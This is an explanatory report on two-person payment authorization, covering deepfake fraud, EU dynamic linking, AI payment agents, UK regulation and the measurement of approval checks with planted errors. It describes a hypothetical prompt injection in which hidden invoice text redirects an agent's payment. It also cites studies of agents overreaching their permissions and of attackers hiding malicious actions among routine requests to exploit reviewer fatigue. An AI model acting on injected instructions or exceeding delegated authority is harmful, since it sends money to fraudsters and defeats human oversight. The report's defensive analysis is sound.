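In January 2024, thieves robbed the engineering firm Arup by deceiving an employee in its Hong Kong finance department, without needing to break into anything. The employee received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. Fortune (2024) reports that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. All of them were fakes made with AI, according to the police account carried by Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

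The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$26 million) to five bank accounts over a week, the South China Morning Post reports. Arup said the thieves had not compromised any of its internal systems, according to Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*. So the employee correctly used his own login to do what he thought his superiors wanted.

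It isn't publicly clear whether Arup required a second employee to release the transfers. A second approver who joined the same call would probably have been convinced too. The call worked rather like a false two-person rule. Several colleagues appeared to agree, but the same fraudsters controlled all of them, so their agreement provided no independent check.

A second approver could have stopped the fraud by hanging up and calling the chief financial officer on the number in the company directory. The call has to use a channel that the fraudster didn't choose, which rules out any number in the original message. The supposed secrecy of the transaction was presumably meant to discourage such a call. A rule that requires a call every time makes this pressure easier to ignore, because nobody has to accuse a senior colleague of being an impostor.

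Neither separate credentials nor a second check of the amount would have stopped this fraud, because the employee sent what the fraudsters had asked for.

### Dynamic linking in European payment law

European law also guards against someone changing a payment after it has been approved. Under rules called strong customer authentication, payers in the EU normally have to prove their identity with two different kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone, before an online payment goes ahead. The same person can supply both, so this isn't a two-person rule. But for remote payments the law also requires *dynamic linking*, which ties the approval to one amount and one payee.

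Article 5 of the EU regulation, which the UK's official legislation site reproduces under *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, sets four requirements. The payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both. The code the bank accepts must correspond to the original amount and to the payee the payer agreed to. Any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code.

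In the steel example, the manufacturer's bank would show the payer "€48,200" and the supplier's identity, and generate a code for that payment once the payer agrees. If malware changes the amount to €84,200 on its way to the bank, or replaces the payee, the code no longer matches the payment and the bank must reject it. The regulation also requires the bank to protect the information on the payer's screen. Without that protection, malware could show one payee while the bank generated a code for another.

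The European Banking Authority (EBA) says that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code, and that the bank can link the code to the payment at any stage before the payer's final authorization.

Batch payments are harder to protect. A company may approve its whole monthly payroll at once, and the code for a batch has to be specific only to the total and the listed payees. If a batch pays €10,000 to one supplier and €90,000 to another, someone could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the payees, so a code tied only to those facts would remain valid. The general duty to protect payment information still applies, but the bank would need another safeguard to catch the swap. According to a question submitted to the EBA, a batch might contain thousands of different account numbers, and no approver will read them all. It would make more sense to show the approver the few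 accounts that are new or have changed since last month.

The regulation also lets banks skip strong customer authentication for some dedicated corporate payment systems if supervisors accept that these are equally secure. A company that wants every approval tied to an amount and payee should therefore check whether its own system does this.

Dynamic linking would have made the Bangladesh theft harder if staff had approved each message on a device outside the compromised network, because a code for one payment can't authorize another. It would not have helped Arup, whose employee agreed to every amount and payee. In the Revlon case, the display used in dynamic linking would have shown nearly $900 million leaving the bank, which might have prompted at least one of the three people to stop.

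### When an AI agent prepares the payment and describes it

Suppose an AI agent does the clerk's work at the manufacturer. It reads the supplier's email, fills in the payment form and adds a note for the checker: "Monthly steel order, matches contract, no changes." The checker has thirty payments to review and relies on the notes.

A fraudster can exploit this without fooling any person. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. The fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text instructing the agent to use new bank details, a technique called prompt injection. The agent pays the fraudster, although the owner never clicked on a malicious link or approved that payment.

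At the manufacturer, the same trick would put the wrong account number on the form while the note still read "no changes". A checker who relied on the note would release a different payment from the one it described. Dynamic linking partly helps, because it requires the bank to make the payer aware of the real amount and payee, whatever the agent has written, and cancels the approval if the agent changes either one afterward. But if the agent entered the fraudster's account from the start and the checker agreed to it, the code would be valid for that account.

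A code tied to the amount and the payee also doesn't cover the reason for the payment. An agent could enter the right supplier and amount for steel that never arrived. The code wouldn't reveal this, so someone has to check the delivery record.

The approval screen should take its details from the payment software, which can read the instruction that the bank will carry out. It should show the account number as well as the supplier's name, because a fraudster can use a familiar name. The software could also compare that number with the one used for earlier payments and show when it was last changed. The checker can read the agent's note after looking at these facts. If the number is new, the checker needs to confirm it with the supplier, using contact details that didn't come from the invoice.

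Small payments need some of this protection too. If an agent may pay anything below £1,000 without approval, a fraudster who guesses the limit could send 50 invoices for £950 and collect £47,500. Limiting the total paid to new accounts would stop most of that, and so would letting the agent pay only existing suppliers at verified bank details. RUSI points out that this is quite different from letting an agent choose whom to pay, and that current rules don't make clear which of the two a customer has agreed to.

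Who bears the loss depends partly on whether the customer authorized the payment. Under UK rules, a bank must promptly refund a payment that the customer did not authorize, but customers can consent in advance, and a business that gave its AI agent authority to pay invoices has arguably done so. A separate scheme reimburses consumers, charities and very small businesses that a fraudster has tricked into sending money. It applies when the fraudster deceives or manipulates "a consumer" and has no rule for deceiving software, so the victim could be left without a refund under either set of rules.

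### What supervisors and payment networks said in 2025 and 2026

British regulators have said a good deal about payments by AI agents but haven't settled many of the rules. In December 2025, Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told Reuters that the main new risk was how fast agents can act. She also said that senior managers would still be accountable for wrongdoing under existing rules (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025).

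The FCA took the same position in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), guidance published in November. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the AI. A firm should work out how to tell that it is dealing with a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did.

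Agents also need their own identity. The Mills Review, a study for the FCA of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, discusses a verifiable "Agent ID" separate from the identity of the person who grants the authority, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The review also calls for customers to be able to limit and revoke an agent's authority. The UK has no official definition of an agent's identity yet, and the review warns that companies may develop incompatible standards.

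A bank may be able to identify an AI agent without knowing what the customer told it to do. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) covers a November conference of The Clearing House, an American payments company, where panelists discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated. A bank might see that an agent spent $400 without knowing that the customer had set a limit of $200. A checker needs the original instruction to compare with the payment, much as a nurse needs the doctor's order. Pinsent Masons reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, listed secure consent, especially for multiple transactions, and liability for wrong or fraudulent payments among the biggest issues.

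The rules are still changing. The FCA said in March 2026 that it would consider whether agent payments need new regulation, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). The Treasury has since acknowledged that the existing rules "may not fully facilitate" agentic AI and, according to Pinsent Masons, is consulting on how to modernize them. By October the FCA was planning a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, PYMNTS reported in *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The same month, the FCA and three other regulators issued a statement through the DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to people's personal agents.

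The EU's proposed payment regulation would close one route around authentication. A merchant can sometimes charge a customer without a fresh approval, as with a subscription. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, explains that a purchase an agent makes at a customer's request doesn't count as such a charge under the position of the Council, which represents the member states. The customer could still give the merchant itself a standing mandate. This distinction is sensible because a mandate to a known merchant at least settles who gets the money, whereas an agent that shops around may choose a payee the customer has never heard of.

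The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists several launches from March and April 2026 that support payments by AI agents, including Visa's Agentic Ready program, Stripe's protocol for payments by machines and a UnionPay system. American Express launched what the association calls the first card-scheme protection for purchases made by agents. That protection may spare a customer a loss, but it doesn't add a second person to check the purchase.

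These products are mostly for shopping, and none of the announcements makes clear whether an agent can give the second approval on a company's payment. Nobody seems to have published how often payment agents send the wrong amount or pay a fraudster. The launches are evidence that companies want agents to make payments, but they provide little evidence of how safely agents can do it.

### Whether AI strengthens the control against error and fraud

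An AI that flags unusual payments should be most useful against mistakes, because people who mistype an amount aren't trying to hide it, and their errors often look strange. A warning about an $81 trillion credit would have been hard to ignore, but ordinary software could have raised it. AI has more to offer when the amount looks plausible, as in the Revlon case, provided that it can compare the original instruction with what is about to leave the bank. If it reads only the payment screen, it may repeat the humans' mistake.

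Fraud is harder to detect because it is rare and the fraudster tries to make the payment look normal. Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a month, of which five are fraudulent, and its AI flags four of the five along with 1% of the legitimate payments. The checker gets about 104 warnings, and only one in 26 is for a real fraud. The warnings could still be worthwhile, because a checker can carefully examine 104 payments but not 10,000. But a checker who has just cleared 25 legitimate payments may be tempted to clear the next one without phoning to confirm it. Fraudsters can also learn what triggers a warning and avoid it.

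Some frauds leave traces anyway. At Arup, 15 transfers to five accounts in a week might have stood out if the accounts were new to the company. A warning would have given the employee, or a second approver, a reason to call London, but it would not have helped if they had asked for an explanation on another video call with the same fraudsters.

Software that enforces separation strengthens the control against a clerk who is rushing or acting dishonestly alone. It would not have stopped either of Citi's mistakes, because enough people took part and none of them noticed the error. It would have stopped the Bangladesh intruders only if there was a required credential they could not obtain. AI can help by searching for links that a fixed rule doesn't cover. It might detect that a maker and a checker always approve from the same device, or that a new supplier shares a bank account with an employee.

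The difference between preventing fraud and preventing error is greatest when an AI holds one of the two credentials. An AI could well be better than a person at catching mistakes, because it can compare every payment with the invoice and the contract, even at times when a person would be tired. It would probably have done at least as well as the official who approved $81 trillion, and the tests of coding agents suggest that an inattentive person may add little.

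Replacing a human approver with an AI is much less attractive as a defense against fraud. A clerk can try small payments to find out what the AI accepts, and a supplier can hide instructions in an invoice, even though a clerk can't bribe or befriend the AI and a call from the chief financial officer won't flatter it. Whoever can change the AI's instructions also controls its approval, so that person must not be able to enter payments. If an AI agent also prepares the payments, a single doctored invoice might deceive both the maker and the checker.

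A company could limit these risks by running the AI checker on a system that neither the maker nor the maker's administrator can access, and by giving it supplier records from a separate source. Under those conditions, an AI approval probably strengthens the control for payments to established suppliers, where mistakes are the main danger and a thief would first have to change an account number. For a new supplier or a changed account, replacing the human checker with an AI weakens the control unless someone still confirms the details through a separate channel, such as a phone call. An AI could make that call too, but the phone number must not come from the invoice.

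## Which decisions need two people, and how to test the rule

A change to a supplier's account number justifies a phone call and a second person's time. Most payments to established suppliers don't, and neither do most commands an AI agent runs. People disagree about AI's role partly because they have different acts in mind. Someone who insists on two humans may be thinking of a missile launch, while someone who is happy with an AI approver may be thinking of a coding agent's request to run tests.

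### Criteria for requiring two people

A company choosing which decisions need two people should start with the worst plausible loss from each. Deleting an old database usually does no harm, but if it holds the only copy of customers' orders, the company may not recover.

Whether anyone can undo the act matters almost as much. A €50,000 transfer between two of a company's own accounts needs less protection than a €5,000 payment to a stranger, because the company can move the €50,000 back. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. Approvers could then treat deleting a database that has a backup differently from deleting one that doesn't.

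Whether to require a second approval depends partly on how long the decision can wait. Waiting until the afternoon does no harm if a payment is due on Friday, but it could do great harm during an outage. If one employee could profit from the act or hide it, that insider risk is a reason to have a second human approve it, even where an AI would catch more typing errors. The company also has to count the requests, because each one takes attention away from the others.

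A dangerous act may not need a second check if other safeguards already cover it. ISMP gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where several people and a computer all recalculate a cancer patient's body surface area, but nobody confirms that the chemotherapy is for the right cycle and day. A second person would be more useful checking the cycle and day. Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Michigan spent years trying to improve compliance with its double checks, with no appreciable change in medication errors. According to the Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021), the hospital's latest efforts included shortening the list of drugs that required a double check.

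The criteria should rely on facts, such as the amount and whether a backup exists, because people may disagree about what is "risky". In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model label 125 agent actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones did.

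Leaving each employee to write the rules also seems unwise. In the first group of participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote their own policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach by an agent than people who approved its actions individually. Individual approval wasn't very reliable either. Across the whole study, people using it approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw.

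Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* shows how a payments company turns such criteria into settings. A business can require approval based on the amount, who is asking, or how many requests arrive in a given period. If AI agents use keys tagged for agents, their refunds, payouts and outbound payments need approval by default. Users can't approve their own requests. But if an account has only one user, Stripe counts the agent as a separate party, so the owner can approve their agent's requests. This gives the owner a chance to stop the agent, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest owner, because only one human has agreed.

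### How many requests two people can check

Suppose a company's agents make 300 requests a day, and the same two people must approve every one. If each approver can spare two hours a day, they have 24 seconds per request.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. Even with the best of four displays, participants approved 24% of the unsafe requests. The median decision with that display took 33 seconds.

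Now suppose the company sorts the requests first. It finds that 240 are easy to undo and need no approval, 50 need one person for a minute each, and 10 need both people. The single approvals take 50 minutes of the approvers' combined four hours. That leaves 190 minutes for the 20 approvals on the last 10 requests, or nine and a half minutes each, which is enough to read an invoice and phone a supplier.

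Professionals also seem to make errors at a higher rate when they check more items. In a study reported by Pharmacy Times, pharmacists made 4.87 errors per 100,000 verified medication orders overall, but 11.11 when they verified more than 400 orders in a shift. Both rates are low, and busy shifts may differ in other ways. The EU limits airport staff to 20 minutes at a time searching X-ray images of bags, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

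Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the reviewer saw all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent the reviewer only the 64% of actions it rated riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The result follows from the assumption about fatigue, and Turan didn't measure any real reviewers, but it shows how asking for more approvals can make a system less safe.

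Many users stop reading approval requests when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that Microsoft wants to send reviewers only the higher-impact or uncertain actions, much as AWS's guidance sorts actions by risk.

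Attackers can exploit fatigue too. In Turan's simulation, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones got past the reviewer 40% of the time when the software sent most routine actions for approval. The software should therefore pause the agent when there is a sudden burst of requests, because sending them all to the approvers would cause the fatigue the attacker is trying to exploit.

### One supplier payment under the four roles

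The case below is invented, but the fraud in it is common. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025. In 2024, an Australian construction firm paid a A$900,000 invoice that came from a supplier's genuine email address. Criminals had got into the supplier's system and changed the account details, according to ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026). The firm's bank recovered most of the money.

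Suppose an AI agent at a manufacturer prepares a payment to a steel supplier. The invoice is for €260,000, but the agent enters €620,000. Three days earlier, a criminal who had broken into the supplier's mailbox sent an email from the supplier's real address announcing a new bank account, and the agent updated the supplier file. The criminal also put the new account number on the invoice. The payment therefore has the wrong amount and the wrong account.

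Maria in purchasing and Tom in treasury can approve payments. Whatever the AI's role, the log records the agent, the employee who runs it, the exact amount and account, the date the bank details changed, and the time of each approval or refusal.

If the AI is the enforcer, it holds the payment and shows Maria the invoice. She types the amount and account number, and then Tom does the same without seeing her entries. Either can refuse, and the software blocks the payment if their entries don't match the form. The log keeps both sets of entries. This catches the wrong amount as soon as one of them types €260,000. The fraud still gets through because they both correctly copy the criminal's account number.

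If the AI is an adviser, Maria reads the invoice and records her decision first. The AI then tells her that the amounts differ and that the account is three days old, and she can change her mind. Tom works from the invoice and the contract, without seeing the AI's comments or Maria's. Only Maria and Tom can refuse. The log keeps the AI's comments and Maria's decisions before and after she saw them. If the AI has misread the amount just as the agent did, Maria gets no warning and may take that as confirmation, so catching the error may depend on Tom. Whether the fraud succeeds depends on how Maria responds to the warning about the account, because if she emails the supplier, the criminal will reply that everything is in order.

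If the company keeps AI out of the approval, Maria and then Tom work from the original documents, and Tom doesn't see her result. Either can refuse. The log shows which documents each opened. There is no AI adviser for hidden text in the invoice to mislead. But nothing draws attention to the new account, and if both are in a hurry and look only at the agent's form, the wrong amount gets through as well.

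If the AI is the second approver, Maria decides first. The AI then checks the invoice against the contract and an older copy of the supplier file, without seeing her decision or the agent's note. Either can refuse. The log should also record the AI's version, the material it received and the name of the employee responsible for it. The AI will probably catch the wrong amount. It may also notice the new account, but if it accepts the email as an explanation, the fraud gets through. A fixed rule could hold the payment until someone phones the supplier. Tom should make that call, because if Maria is working with the criminal, she can falsely report that the supplier confirmed the account.

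This payment is a strong candidate for two-person authorization because it is large, hard to recover, not urgent and attractive to a dishonest insider. But requiring two people doesn't by itself stop the fraud in any of the four versions. Someone also has to contact the supplier using details already on file, as Financial Fraud Action UK advises before any change to bank details.

The company would do better to require two people three days earlier, when the bank details change, because properly confirming that one change protects all the payments that follow. New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office explains that once fraudulent details are in place, every later payment goes to the fraudster. The Fraud Advisory Panel's *Invoice fraud* (2021) describes a British charity that accepted a bogus change, paid two invoices to the new account and lost more than £90,000.

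### Emergency override

The company has to decide in advance who may use an emergency override and for which acts. For example, people in a few on-call roles might be allowed to restart a service or restore a backup.

Patients Know Best's *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* describes an override for medical records. A clinician selects an option saying they need access for the patient's safety, and the software warns that it will log the event. Access ends when the clinician logs out. Registered patients are emailed about the access, and the organization's privacy officer receives a report of every use.

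A company could copy most of this for its approval gate. Anyone who overrides the gate should type a reason in their own words, since an auditor can learn little from one picked from a menu. Each override should cover only one act. The software should immediately notify the bypassed approver and the owner of whatever the act affects. Someone who didn't take part should review the override by the next working day, while people still remember what happened.

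An emergency override also requires evidence of the emergency that doesn't come from the person asking for the money. Monitoring software shows an outage to everyone on the team, but an email may be the only evidence that a supplier will stop deliveries unless it gets paid today. The Serious Fraud Office notes that criminals who impersonate a chief executive often ask for an urgent transfer. A change of bank details should therefore have no override.

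How often people override the rule shows whether it fits the work. Suppose 200 acts a month need two people. One override might be a real emergency, but 20 would mean people bypass the rule for one act in ten. If most overrides happen at night, the company probably has too few approvers on call. If they all involve one kind of act, the rule may be too broad. If one employee overrides the rule far more often than colleagues in the same job, someone should find out why. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) applied this kind of analysis to the override log of a large Dutch hospital to help it detect misuse. A year without any overrides also needs an explanation, because employees may be sharing credentials instead.

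Requiring an override too often makes it routine. The AMA's *Are "Break-the-Glass" functions required for employee EHR access?* advises health systems not to require an override for every employee's patient record, and to restrict only the records of employees who ask for it.

### How to measure whether the second approval works

Refusal rates are easy to measure but hard to interpret. A checker who refuses 1% of payments may be careless, or the people preparing them may rarely make mistakes. Claude Code users often refuse plans, and those refusals are just as ambiguous.

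Planted errors let an organization estimate from its checkers' refusals how many real errors they miss. Suppose checkers catch 60% of the planted errors in a quarter and also stop 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 20 real errors (12 ÷ 0.6), and about eight got through.

The company also has to count the legitimate requests that a checker refuses. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants with a conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests and 92% of legitimate ones. Those who saw a statement of the action's combined effect, with links to the evidence, approved only 24% of unsafe requests, but also fewer legitimate ones (86%).

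Time per approval is mainly useful for identifying approvals that were too quick for a proper review, such as four seconds for a twelve-page contract. A screen left open for ten minutes doesn't prove that anyone read it. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fuller display and 16 seconds with the conventional prompt. An AI adviser that halves the time might be removing wasted effort or discouraging people from checking, and only the catch rate can show which.

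To find out whether AI advice helps, the company can randomly show it for some requests and hide it for others, then compare how many planted errors people catch. It should run this test with one approver and with two, because advice that helps one person may also make two people miss the same errors.

The number of errors to plant depends on the difference the company wants to detect. In the trial of independent double checks, nurses caught 66.3% of errors alone and 77.7% in pairs. For two catch rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard formula for the number of planted errors in each group is

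*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a difference between 66.3% and 77.7% takes about 240 errors per group, or 480 in total. Rounding the rates to 66% and 78% lowers this to 216 per group. Detecting a difference half as large, between 66% and 72%, takes about 930 per group.

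These numbers assume that each result is independent, but one careless approver can miss twenty errors in a row. Hossain and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis because treating their participants' 960 decisions as independent would have overstated the precision. If different people work under each condition, each person sees 20 planted errors, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the company needs about 470 planted errors per group, nearly twice as many.

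Few companies can plant 480 errors in live work. At one planted error per 50 requests, that would take 24,000 requests, or more than nine years for a company that has cut its two-person decisions to ten per working day. Such a company could use simulated sessions instead, as the nurses' trial did, although people may be more alert in them.

A smaller test can still reveal a very weak check. If approvers catch 20 of 30 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 49% and 81%. That range is too wide to distinguish a catch rate of 66% from one of 78%, but it rules out a check that catches only one error in seven.

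A test of AI advice needs some errors that the AI misses. If the AI misses 5% of the planted errors, a group of 240 errors includes only about 12 that it misses, too few to show how people behave when the advice is wrong. The company should plant extra errors that the AI misses and report the results for them separately.

### Organizations that plant errors

Airports have the most experience with seeded errors. Their X-ray machines add fake images of weapons and bombs to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When screeners see something suspicious, they press a button and immediately learn whether the threat was fake. If it was, they examine the bag again without the added image.

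Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these tests from 728 screeners at one European airport in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more of the real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. The screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. A company that plants errors should therefore expect its approvers to catch a smaller share of real frauds than of planted errors, which would make the estimate of eight missed errors above too low.

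An individual's score becomes reliable only after many tests. The airport needed about 100 tests per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues consider that enough for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for one person. Reaching 0.8 took 214 tests on average, which would take about four years for an approver who gets one planted error a week. Easy tests are also of little use, because once screeners caught about 90% of the images, their scores were too similar to compare.

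The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, tests its analysts with mock evidence disguised as ordinary casework. In other American laboratories, analysts know when they are taking a proficiency test, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016). CSAFE, a forensic statistics center, reports that the Houston laboratory began the program in 2015 and aims for mock cases equal to 5% of each section's output in the previous year. In one count of 901 completed test cases, analysts recognized only 51 as tests, and the laboratory judged all 901 results satisfactory. These results are reassuring about the analysts, but a test that nobody ever fails can't show where the process is weakest.

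Other organizations run occasional tests. *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies* (2013) used fictitious patients with prescribing errors to test 57 pharmacies. A board member tested the payment controls of the steel company Infrabuild with an AI-generated invoice, according to Eftsure's *What one board member's AI-generated invoice revealed about Infrabuild's payment controls*. No company seems to have published how many planted errors its payment approvers catch over time.

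### The ethics and side effects of planting errors

Testing people without their consent can do lasting damage. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the developers who maintain the Linux operating system, to see whether reviewers would notice. Edge (2021), in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*, reports that a leading maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, then set about removing many changes submitted from the university's email addresses. In an apology reproduced in *Linux banned University of Minnesota for sending buggy patches* (2021), the researchers said they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the flawed changes, and they acknowledged wasting reviewers' effort.

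An employer can avoid that dilemma by telling staff that it plants errors, without saying when or where, and asking for their agreement. The airport's screeners knew the system monitored them, and the tests still predicted how well they caught real items.

Tests can also do harm if people fear punishment. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails, and CREST's *Phishing your staff* warns that fear of being caught can cause resentment and stop them from reporting real incidents. CREST found that simulations followed by brief training changed behavior without harming well-being. An approver who misses a planted error should therefore see what they missed soon afterward, and a single miss should not count against them.

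Planting errors also changes the behavior it measures. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, so planted threats can keep screeners alert as well as test them. The measured catch rate may therefore not last if the tests stop. But screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume that a bag is safe once the system confirms that it projected nothing, so airports also need tests with real items.

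A planted test payment must not be able to leave the company, even if both approvers accept it. Someone has to keep a secret list of the tests so that the payment software can stop them at the last step. But an employee whose theft fails could add the payment to the list afterward and claim it was a test. To prevent this, the company should record each test before it begins and have any addition to the list approved by two people who cannot enter or release payments.
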